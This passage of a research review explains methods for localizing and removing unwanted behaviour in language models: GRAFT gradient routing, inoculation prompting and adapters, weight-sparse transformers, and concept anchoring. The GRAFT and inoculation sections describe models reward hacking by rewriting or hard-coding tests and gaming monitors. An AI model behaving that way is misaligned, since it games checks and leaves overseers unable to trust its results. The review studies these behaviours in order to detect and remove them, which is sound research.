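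The monitor still influenced the retain adapter in these runs, because the deployment-configuration updates, a fifth of each batch, used the same hackable task and penalized flagged attempts. When the team replaced those updates with ones on prompts that didn't allow cheating, GRAFT again ended with no cheating, but the improvement on the tasks may have come from the added prompts.

The team then made the monitor miss some of the hacks it could detect. GRAFT often reduced cheating significantly even when the monitor flagged only 10% of these hacks. It left less cheating than penalties did at every detection rate, though task performance was often worse.

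### A 32-billion-parameter model that copies transcripts

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed examples. Qwen3-32B learned from transcripts of stronger models working on programming tasks, and half of the transcripts contained cheating. Ward and colleagues labeled a random 20% of the cheating transcripts and routed those to the forget adapter. Nearly all the other transcripts, including the unlabeled cheating ones, updated both adapters.

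They tested the models on 99 new tasks with exploitable tests, sometimes adding a prompt that told the model to look for exploits. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated, and it matched the rate of correct solutions of a model trained only on honest transcripts. The honestly trained model and the original model each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and the two-adapter design without routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had only one training run, and each model attempted each task once with this prompt. Zero cases in 99 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

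The results with an ordinary prompt give no reason to think that routing helped. GRAFT cheated rarely, but so did nearly every other method, at rates under roughly 5%, including the version without routing. That version also solved more tasks than GRAFT.

The zero is also odd if GRAFT only deletes what the model learned about cheating. Deleting the forget adapter leaves the frozen weights unchanged, and those weights alone cheated on about 30% of tasks with the same prompt, so the retain adapter must have learned something that works against cheating. The forget adapter may have pushed toward cheating so strongly that the honest transcripts trained the retain adapter to push back. For example, if a network's output is $a + b$, the target is 1, and $b$ has risen to 2, then training lowers $a$ to $-1$, and deleting $b$ leaves an output of $-1$. Ward and colleagues add that a model that won't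 cheat when the user asks it to may not be desirable, because it is ignoring instructions.

### Three explanations

The monitor missed many hacks in these experiments, and those hacks updated both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter learned so little from them.

The model may rarely try undetected hacks. An undetected hack brings no advantage if the model already earns the extra reward through one that the monitor flags, as in the group of answers with "actually". This fits Countdown, where the undetected hacks never became common. But a lack of exploration can't explain the results of the 32-billion-parameter experiment, where the transcripts were fixed in advance, or of the toy tasks in which the model produced undetected hacks throughout training.

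Undetected hacks may also cause only small updates. If the forget adapter already makes all cheating likely, the model has less to learn from another example. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation. It is close to what Cloud and colleagues originally described as absorption, in which features learned from labeled examples reduce the error on related unlabeled ones.

Ward and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a smaller share of each update goes to the retain adapter because the update strengthens features that the forget adapter already has. They describe their evidence for this as weak. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, gradient sizes didn't differ strongly between the two adapters, whereas they did between the forget and retain parameters in the pretraining experiments by Shilov and colleagues. The main support is indirect. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, GRAFT did better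 than a method that trained the forget adapter on the labeled cheating beforehand and then kept it fixed, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation.

### Supplying the bad behavior during training

That method, the inoculation adapter, belongs to a family of methods that make a model behave badly during training and remove the cause afterward, so that the model has less need to learn the behavior itself. GRAFT arguably belongs to this family too.

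Inoculation prompting is the simplest of these methods. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the given test. When tested without the instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same data without it. Because the instruction already asked for cheating, training put less pressure on the model to cheat by default.

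How well an inoculation prompt works depends heavily on its wording. In an experiment on models that flatter users, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective. The bad behavior can also return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt and still behaved badly under several other system prompts, including a harmless one.

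Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training to push it toward the bad behavior. An inoculation adapter instead learns the behavior from separate examples, then stays frozen while a second adapter learns the task. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these adapters with prompts and vectors in nine setups. The adapters gave the best trade-offs between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. They also worked for behaviors that a prompt couldn't bring out, such as answering in a cipher the model didn't yet know. With the simplest version, far fewer prompts could trigger the bad behavior afterward.

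An inoculation adapter needs examples of the bad behavior before the main training starts. GRAFT's forget adapter learns the behavior as it appears, which should help with hacks that nobody anticipated, provided the monitor flags some of them.

In the Countdown experiment, inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models trained with them solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model. But when Ward and colleagues changed the game so that only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, without using a monitor during training. Inoculation prompting is much simpler, and it may be enough for tasks that only sometimes allow cheating.

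### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT often leaves the model worse at its task than a penalty does. Unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so some of the skill probably ends up in the forget adapter and disappears when that adapter is deleted.

A worse failure occurs when the model stops attempting the task. In a harder version of the sorting task, where copying the list unsorted could earn a reward, the model had trouble telling which prompts allowed this hack and copied the list every time. That left no correct sorting to reinforce, and GRAFT couldn't help because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

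GRAFT can also depend on deployment-configuration updates, the only updates that directly train the model in the form developers will release. Leaving them out made no significant difference in Countdown, but performance fell to near zero in two of the toy tasks and below the starting model's in a third. Developers may have trouble finding realistic tasks that they know are free of exploits, so Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check.

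The monitor must also detect enough of the hacks. In three of the toy tasks, the team swapped which hacks the monitor could and couldn't detect. GRAFT still removed the cheating in two of them, where the monitor continued to flag a substantial share of it. In the third, the addition task, the finished model cheated about 60% of the time. The retain adapter learns the unflagged hacks if what the forget adapter learns from the flagged ones doesn't carry over to them.

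The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules. Developers are more likely to use language-model monitors, whose errors are less regular, and Ward and colleagues didn't test how those errors would interact with routing. Developers with several monitors could combine the two approaches, using the most reliable monitors for penalties and the others for routing.

### Doing without labels

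In a concurrent blog post that Ward and colleagues cite, an experimenter tried to separate the gradients without labeling any of the model's attempts. The experimenter took about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions and averaged the differences between the model's activations on each pair. This average is a steering vector, a direction that should point from honest solutions toward cheating.

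At first, the experimenter used this direction to decide which attempts to route. In an early test, routing with it removed all the cheating, but so did routing with a direction that contrasted vampires with werewolves. The experimenter had added ready-made cheating solutions to the first training batches to save time, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own writing. Once the model had to discover the cheating itself, none of the label-free directions classified attempts well enough for routing.

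The experimenter then gave up masking and used the direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, with opposite signs. Both adapters trained on all the data. After training, the model cheated on 52.9% of test prompts with both adapters on and 19.5% after deletion. A control run with the signs reversed cheated on about 22% after deletion. Each evaluation used only 32 prompts, so the difference between the runs is less than one prompt, and the direction may have contributed little. For now, labeling at least some of the cheating works much better.

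These were LoRA adapters, which may have made the task harder. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviors less well than added neurons did. Two LoRA adapters add to the same weight matrix, giving $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ could each be any matrix, every unmasked example would change both by exactly the same amount. LoRA adapters are more restricted, but a weaker version of this effect probably remains. In GRAM, the design with a module for each sensitive subject, however, the type of module made little difference.

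### Starting after pretraining

Cloud's team had failed to localize a subject during fine-tuning. GRAFT succeeds at this stage partly because it freezes the old weights and confines new learning to the adapters, rather than rearranging what the model already knows. It also targets behavior the model barely shows beforehand, such as replacing the tests in a game of Countdown.

Routing can therefore begin after pretraining for behavior that is new in fine-tuning, but it cannot isolate knowledge already spread through the frozen weights. Ward and colleagues showed this limit by giving their Countdown models programming problems in a similar format. The original model cheated on 11.5% of them. The GRAFT model cheated on 39.6% with both adapters on and 9.9% after deletion, which is close to the original model's rate.

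The forget adapter may not contain much of the skill needed to cheat, either. Cloud and colleagues warn that a small set of newly trained parameters may only activate abilities the network already had. A model that can write programs can presumably already write a test that always passes. If so, deleting the forget adapter would remove the inclination to cheat but leave the ability in the frozen weights.

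### A goal or a set of behaviors

A model that cheats might be pursuing a goal, or it might only be repeating tricks that training reinforced. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. If the grading changed, a reward-seeking model would look for new exploits, whereas a model that had only learned tricks would repeat the ones it knew.

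Some evidence suggests that the forget adapter learned more than the particular tricks it trained on. On the programming problems, the model with both adapters on mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers, which Countdown doesn't allow. In the toy tasks, flagging some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the others.

But the carryover was narrow. Those programming problems used almost the same layout as Countdown, with one solution file and one test file. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompts that differed more from the training format. Hard-coding persisted in one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model cheated at about the original model's rate even with the forget adapter on. Ward and colleagues didn't test whether the model represented its grader. In the toy tasks, a hack could be as simple as adding "indeed" to a sentence.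 GRAFT seems to have localized a family of related behaviors, which is closer to a goal than virology is but falls short of a general drive for reward.

None of the reported runs continued training after the deletion. Cloud and colleagues had suggested either ending training at the deletion or continuing only with carefully labeled data, because further training could bring a disposition back.

The Countdown numbers suggest how quickly ordinary reinforcement learning might undo the work. After deletion, the model still cheated in 1.6% of attempts, and training used groups of 16 attempts per prompt. If the cheating is spread evenly over prompts, the chance that a group contains at least one case is

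$$1 - 0.984^{16} \approx 0.23$$

so nearly a quarter of the groups would include a hack for training to reinforce, with no forget adapter left to take up the learning. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy with both adapters, doing all further training on that copy with routing still on, and deleting the forget adapter again before each release. The separation would then have to hold through every round of training, and the Countdown runs lasted only 200 steps.

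## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognizes at least some cheating, and the methods for isolating biology or virology need labeled text. A developer who doesn't yet know which concepts will matter could instead try to make everything in the network easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. They hoped each behavior would then depend on a few parts with a few connections between them, which a person could trace.

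### How training removes connections

The models follow the design of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. After each training step, the training code keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. All the weights are in use at the start, and the share kept falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. A milder rule for activations lets about one in four be nonzero.

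Deleted weights still receive gradients, so they can return. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights and currently holds 0.80, 0.05, 0 and 0. The next step changes these to 0.81, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.01. The third weight is now larger than the second, so the matrix becomes 0.81, 0, 0.06 and 0, and one connection has moved. A deleted weight has to outgrow a kept weight in a single step, because otherwise the code resets it to zero. Large weights are therefore probably safe, but the smallest kept weights can still be replaced.

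### Why few connections keep a concept compact

Suppose one neuron writes a concept into the residual stream and three later neurons read it. This takes four nonzero weights if the concept occupies one channel, and forty if it is spread over ten. An ordinary network has all those weights anyway, so spreading the concept requires no extra ones. In a sparse network, where few weights can be nonzero, spreading it would leave 36 fewer for other uses.

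Sparsity also discourages rotations that wouldn't affect an ordinary network's performance, because a rotation usually makes zero weights nonzero. For example, a two-by-two identity matrix has two nonzero entries, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives it four, each 0.71 or −0.71. Sparse training therefore favors aligning concepts with individual channels.

Swapping two channels, along with all their weights, leaves the number of zeros unchanged, so the sparsity constraint doesn't determine which channel represents a concept. Cloud's team chose a dimension for California before training began, but with weight sparsity alone, a developer can't reserve a channel for the concept of cheating and has to search for the channel that represents it after training.

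### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out some behavior. Gao and colleagues used 20 simple Python tasks to look for circuits, each task with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They call each neuron, attention channel, and point where a block reads or writes a residual channel a node. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To isolate a circuit, they leave the model's weights alone and learn a mask $m_i$ for each node, equal to 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The masks minimize

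$$L_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i$$

where $c$ sets the price of keeping a node. A node that goes is frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input. This is mean ablation. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token.

A sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model (one without the zeros) that predicted Python equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged the sparse model's performance on that task.

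### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

An attention head in a later layer then carries this information to the end of the string. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and takes an average of those tokens' values, weighted toward the ones whose keys match the query best. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is always about the same. Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 19 other tokens. The scores are 10 and 0, so the opening quote gets

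$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+19} \approx 99.9\%$$

of the attention. If the value is $+1$ for a double quote and $-1$ for a single one, the head outputs almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$, which is enough to choose the closing mark.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's two channels. The other 32 connect these parts to the rest of the model, so deleting the parts could well affect more than quotation marks. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

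They also traced a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head detects a nested list when that average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

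This second circuit is much less isolated. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Weight sparsity therefore doesn't entirely remove the need to name a concept, though the developer can do it after training instead of before. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, adds that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

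### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed, zeros included, gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, because the same number of connections can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes scaling as a challenge.

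Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. SGTM had a compute penalty of only about 5% on general topics. The two methods do different things, but the gap shows how much extra computation it can take to make a whole network interpretable when only one subject matters.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Skipping scattered zeros breaks up the blocks, so the work moves to units about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros saves time only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. The chip can also speed up multiplication for matrices with at least two zeros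 in every group of four numbers, but at most by a factor of two, and the team usually gained less.

Training requires three large multiplications for each weight matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to find the gradient of the weights. The first two can skip the zeros, but the third can't easily do so because the code uses the gradients of deleted weights to decide which should return. The three take about equal work in a dense model, so even skipping every zero in the first two would leave about a third of the work. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros.

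Gao and colleagues think better software could help a lot, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" of having clean connections. Gao's main aim, as described on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that researchers could study. Training the most capable models this way is unlikely ever to be practical.

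Limiting how many neurons are active at once, while leaving the weights dense, may take less compute than training with almost all weights at zero. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that this produces neurons that mostly have a single meaning, and that making the model moderately wider can make up for extreme sparsity. But a neuron that is rarely active can still connect to thousands of others, so the method doesn't by itself make connections easy to trace.

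### Bridges to ordinary models

Because dense models need far less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain them. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, placing a pair of maps, called a bridge, before each attention block and MLP. One map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

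Researchers can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to change the same concept in the dense model. If the channel's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting one, the change to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,d$$

where $d$ is the bridge's vector for that channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. The team tried this with the channel for the type of quotation mark. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, it sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. A second channel, which tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

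A bridge helps find a concept in the dense model but doesn't change how the model stores it. If the dense model trains further, its concepts can move as freely as before, and the bridge would presumably need refitting.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets sparse parts from a finished model more directly. Its method approximates each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so that every unit between $A$ and $B$ connects a few inputs to a few outputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model this way, then fine-tuned only the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training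 text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

On two of the four tasks Yan and colleagues tested, removing the circuit found by pruning from the sparse model trained from scratch barely hurt performance, or even improved it. Either the circuit contained the wrong parts, or other parts of the model could do the same job. But this model kept about a third of its weights, hundreds of times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the result may not apply to those.

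### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on children's stories with two-layer models that had about a million nonzero weights. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did. Drori also found that the circuits often didn't match what the full models were doing.

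In one check, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he," needed about 10 nodes.

A search over masks can create behavior that the full model lacks, because it chooses which nodes to remove. Suppose that after a female name, one node adds 2 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 2. In the full model they cancel, so the name has no effect. If the mask removes only the second node, the pruned model predicts "when".

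Layer normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, can have a similar effect. A signal of size 1 in a vector of length 10 becomes 0.1 after rescaling to length 1. If pruning removes everything else in the vector, the same signal becomes 1, ten times stronger. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active for male names in the full model, but after pruning it was active for female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. An auditor who labeled these nodes from the pruned circuit would be wrong about what they do in the full model, which is the one people use.

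The circuits could also generalize differently from the full model. Drori used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. In the pruning data, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second name and almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

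Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than mean ablation, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the OpenAI circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each removed node's activation with values it takes on other inputs, and in their early results that test was much harder to pass. One commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't rely on a convenient combination of deletions. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

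Counting edges also favors sparse models, since each of their nodes has fewer edges to begin with. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, using image classifiers that had 70% or 90% of their weights removed after ordinary training. The circuit for recognizing one class of image had about a third or a ninth as many weights as in the original model, but slightly more nodes. Zhang controlled for the effect of layer normalization and compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. The classifiers kept far more of their weights than the sparsest OpenAI models and weren't trained under a sparsity constraint from the start, so there may have been less pressure on them to reorganize. Drori's replication counted nodes and still found an advantage for sparse language models, but its main comparison lacked Zhang's controls.

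### Testing one weight at a time

Removing a single weight from an otherwise intact model avoids most of these problems, because the search can't combine that deletion with others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) used this approach in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* to investigate how many of the surviving MLP weights have a simple role. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to recognize such places.

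To test a rule, they removed the weight and restored it only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repairs is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight, 2.0010 without it, and 2.0001 with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The recovery, or the share of the added loss that this removes, is 0.9. A second test restored the weight only where the rule didn't apply. If the loss is then 2.0008, the recovery is only 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, or 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count.

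One weight in the OpenAI model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from", and its rule recovered all of the damage. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rule worked on new text. The stricter last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new texts passed and was reliably above a baseline.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
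| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training data. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change how the models ranked.

Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may still have clear roles, because the rules could use only nearby tokens, not the meaning of a passage. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

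Single weights can have narrower roles than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights implement separate rules for numbers with one, two or three digits. If concepts that matter for safety divide in the same way, developers might be able to make finer edits than deleting whole neurons.

### Further training, and goals

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori fine-tuned a finished sparse model to see whether its circuits stayed in place. The result would probably depend on how fine-tuning treated the zeroed weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would start to make them nonzero from the first step, as happened to the second weight in the two-weight network once its mask was removed. Adding a LoRA adapter would have much the same effect, since the product of its two matrices is usually dense. Deleting the smallest weights after each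 step would keep the model sparse, but the set of nonzero weights could still change.

Developers could also freeze the pattern of zeros and train only the nonzero values, as Yan and colleagues did with their factors. This would prevent new connections from forming, but the values could still change enough to alter which concept a neuron represents.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from dense models. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, presented in 2025, tracked circuits for mathematical tasks during fine-tuning. The nodes stayed largely the same, but the edges changed significantly. If sparse models behave similarly, further training might preserve the neurons in a circuit but change the small set of connections that made it readable. Yan and colleagues point out that a version of their method needs only the weights and no data, so researchers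 could apply it at every training step to see how circuits change. They leave this to future work.

The 20 tasks concern local details of Python, such as brackets, indentation and the type of a variable, and none involves a goal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the announcement, asked how the method would scale to the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of cases, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does. So far they have tried bridges only on quotation marks and line endings.

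## Fixing a concept to a chosen direction from the start of training

After training a model with weight sparsity, a developer has to search for the channel that represents a concept. A developer can instead choose the location first and add penalties to the loss that pull the concept there. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using networks small enough to plot. Cloud's team had tied "California" to one dimension by masking gradients. Sparse Concept Anchoring instead shapes the activations directly. It can also start at the first training step because it needs no earlier checkpoint for comparison.

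### The loss terms

The network rescales the activation vector at one layer to length 1. Every input then becomes a point on a sphere, and only the direction of the vector carries information. Call this vector $z$, and let $v$ be the direction chosen for the concept, also of length 1. The total loss is the task loss plus these penalties, each with its own weight:

| Penalty | Formula | Examples it applies to |
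|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average of $(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs in a batch | All |
| Attraction | $1 - z \cdot v$ | Labeled examples of the concept |
| Repulsion from a dimension | $z_1^2$ | All |
| Repulsion from a direction $u$ | $\max(0,\, z \cdot u)$ | All |

Separation keeps the points from bunching together. Because of the high power, it acts only on points that are very close to each other. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001. Attraction is 0 when a labeled example points exactly along $v$, 1 when it is at right angles, and 2 when it points the opposite way. The two repulsion terms clear a region for the concept. They need no labels because they apply to all examples, including examples of the concept.

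Some concepts don't fit on one direction, such as hue, which runs around a circle. For these, a second kind of attraction penalizes the square of every coordinate outside a chosen group of dimensions. It doesn't constrain how the network arranges the concept within the group.

### Suppressing red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained autoencoders to reproduce colors, each given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. In their first design, the middle layer had four numbers, and they assigned red to the direction $(1,0,0,0)$. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labeled "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable, with pure red labeled only 8% of the time and similar colors even less often.

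Labels were applied to 0.09% of the examples, but this figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. The examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colors, so each color came up about 188 times, and roughly 15 of the labels would have gone to pure red itself. A concept in ordinary text takes far more forms than red does on this grid, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect it may need a larger share of labels.

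They trained 60 networks per experiment from different random starting weights, and in all 60 red ended up where they had assigned it. They then suppressed red by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

An orange at $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0.8, 0, 0)$, a change of size 0.6. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error grows with the square of that change, so the error for this orange should be about 36% of the error for red. Colors at right angles to red shouldn't change. The displayed network closely matched this pattern, with no measurable damage to lime, purple or the grays.

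Red itself becomes a vector of zeros, which the decoder never saw in training. Fraser and Wielopolski assumed that the decoder would then output middle gray. Middle gray has 0.5 of each color, while pure red has 1 of red and 0 of the others, so all three amounts would be off by 0.5, for a mean squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The measured error was 0.284. The 0.25 figure, which they call a theoretical bound, is a prediction that depends on which gray the decoder outputs. Suppressed red actually came out dark gray. A gray of brightness 0.085 would give an error of 0.284, and black would give 0.333.

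This matters for the method's main selling point. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, describes the side effects of deletion as bounded by geometry instead of measured afterward. Geometry determines how far suppression moves each activation, but the resulting change in the output depends on the rest of the network, which makes up nearly all of a language model.

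### Why deleting red also destroyed cyan

Suppression happens each time the network runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski set to zero all the weights that write to or read from its dimension. The error on red rose by 0.33, as intended, but the error on cyan also rose, by 0.34.

Cyan is the color farthest from red, and the network had placed it at the opposite end of red's axis, near $(-1,0,0,0)$. Nothing in the loss discouraged this, because the attraction term applies only to examples labeled red. Deletion removes both ends of the axis, so it affects cyan as well as red. Suppression had left cyan intact because the version in the paper's appendix acts only on activations that point toward red. The simpler formula above would have suppressed cyan too.

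The damage is severe because the network rescales after the deletion. Suppose the encoder's output for cyan is $(-2, 0.1, 0.1, 0)$ before rescaling. Setting the first number to zero gives $(0, 0.1, 0.1, 0)$, and rescaling stretches this to about $(0, 0.71, 0.71, 0)$, which the decoder turns into a different color.

The attraction term ties a concept to its assigned dimension but doesn't keep other concepts out of that dimension. An auditor who checked that red activated its assigned dimension would have found no problem, but deleting that dimension would still have destroyed cyan.

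The second design added repulsion, both from the first dimension as a whole and from the direction opposite red. Deleting the dimension now raised the error on red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other listed colors intact. If deletion turned red into a random color, the expected error would be 1/3, close to the observed increase. But solid black would also give an error of exactly 1/3, so the match is weak evidence for either outcome.

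Repulsion may not explain all of the improvement, since the second design also had a fifth dimension and an extra hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder. Two of Fraser's lab notebooks, with one run each, suggest that the larger network helped. *Experiment 2.8* trained a network with four dimensions, using repulsion only from the direction opposite red. Deletion spared cyan but damaged yellow, magenta and many muted colors, because the colors pushed away from that direction had crowded into the half of the sphere around red. *Experiment 2.9* added a dimension, more layers and a penalty that kept grays away from red's axis. Deletion then affected mainly red, with moderate errors at yellow and magenta.

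Four dimensions were too few, plausibly because a color has three independent amounts and a vector of four numbers with a fixed length has only three degrees of freedom. Clearing out most of one dimension would then leave too little space for everything else. A fifth dimension adds one spare degree of freedom.

In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colors to two of four dimensions and then deleted both together. The network could no longer reproduce hue but still reproduced black, gray and white.

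Deletion might leave a trace for an attacker to find. In the cyan example, the vector's length before rescaling fell from 2 to 0.14, and a deleted red would shrink in the same way. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that unusually short vectors could reveal which inputs the developer had targeted. They didn't test how quickly the network would relearn red.

### The best of 60 runs

The errors above come from hand-picked networks. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each run's selectivity as the $R^2$ between the error on each color and a power of that color's similarity to red. A score of 1 means similarity to red fully predicts the pattern of errors. They also measured how well each network reproduced colors and how closely it followed the intended arrangement. They discarded every run that another run beat across these three measures, which left 4 of the 60 runs for suppression and 22 of the 60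 for deletion. From those left, they displayed the most selective one.

| Intervention | All 60 runs | Displayed network |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, first design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Deletion, second design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression was reliable, so the choice of network hardly affects that result. Deletion was much less reliable, and the researchers chose the network with the best score and then reported that score, which makes deletion look better than in a typical run. The score is also less well justified for deletion. For suppression, the researchers compared the error with the square of similarity, which follows from the argument about orange. For deletion, they used the cube because it matched the relationship they observed, which they explain only tentatively.

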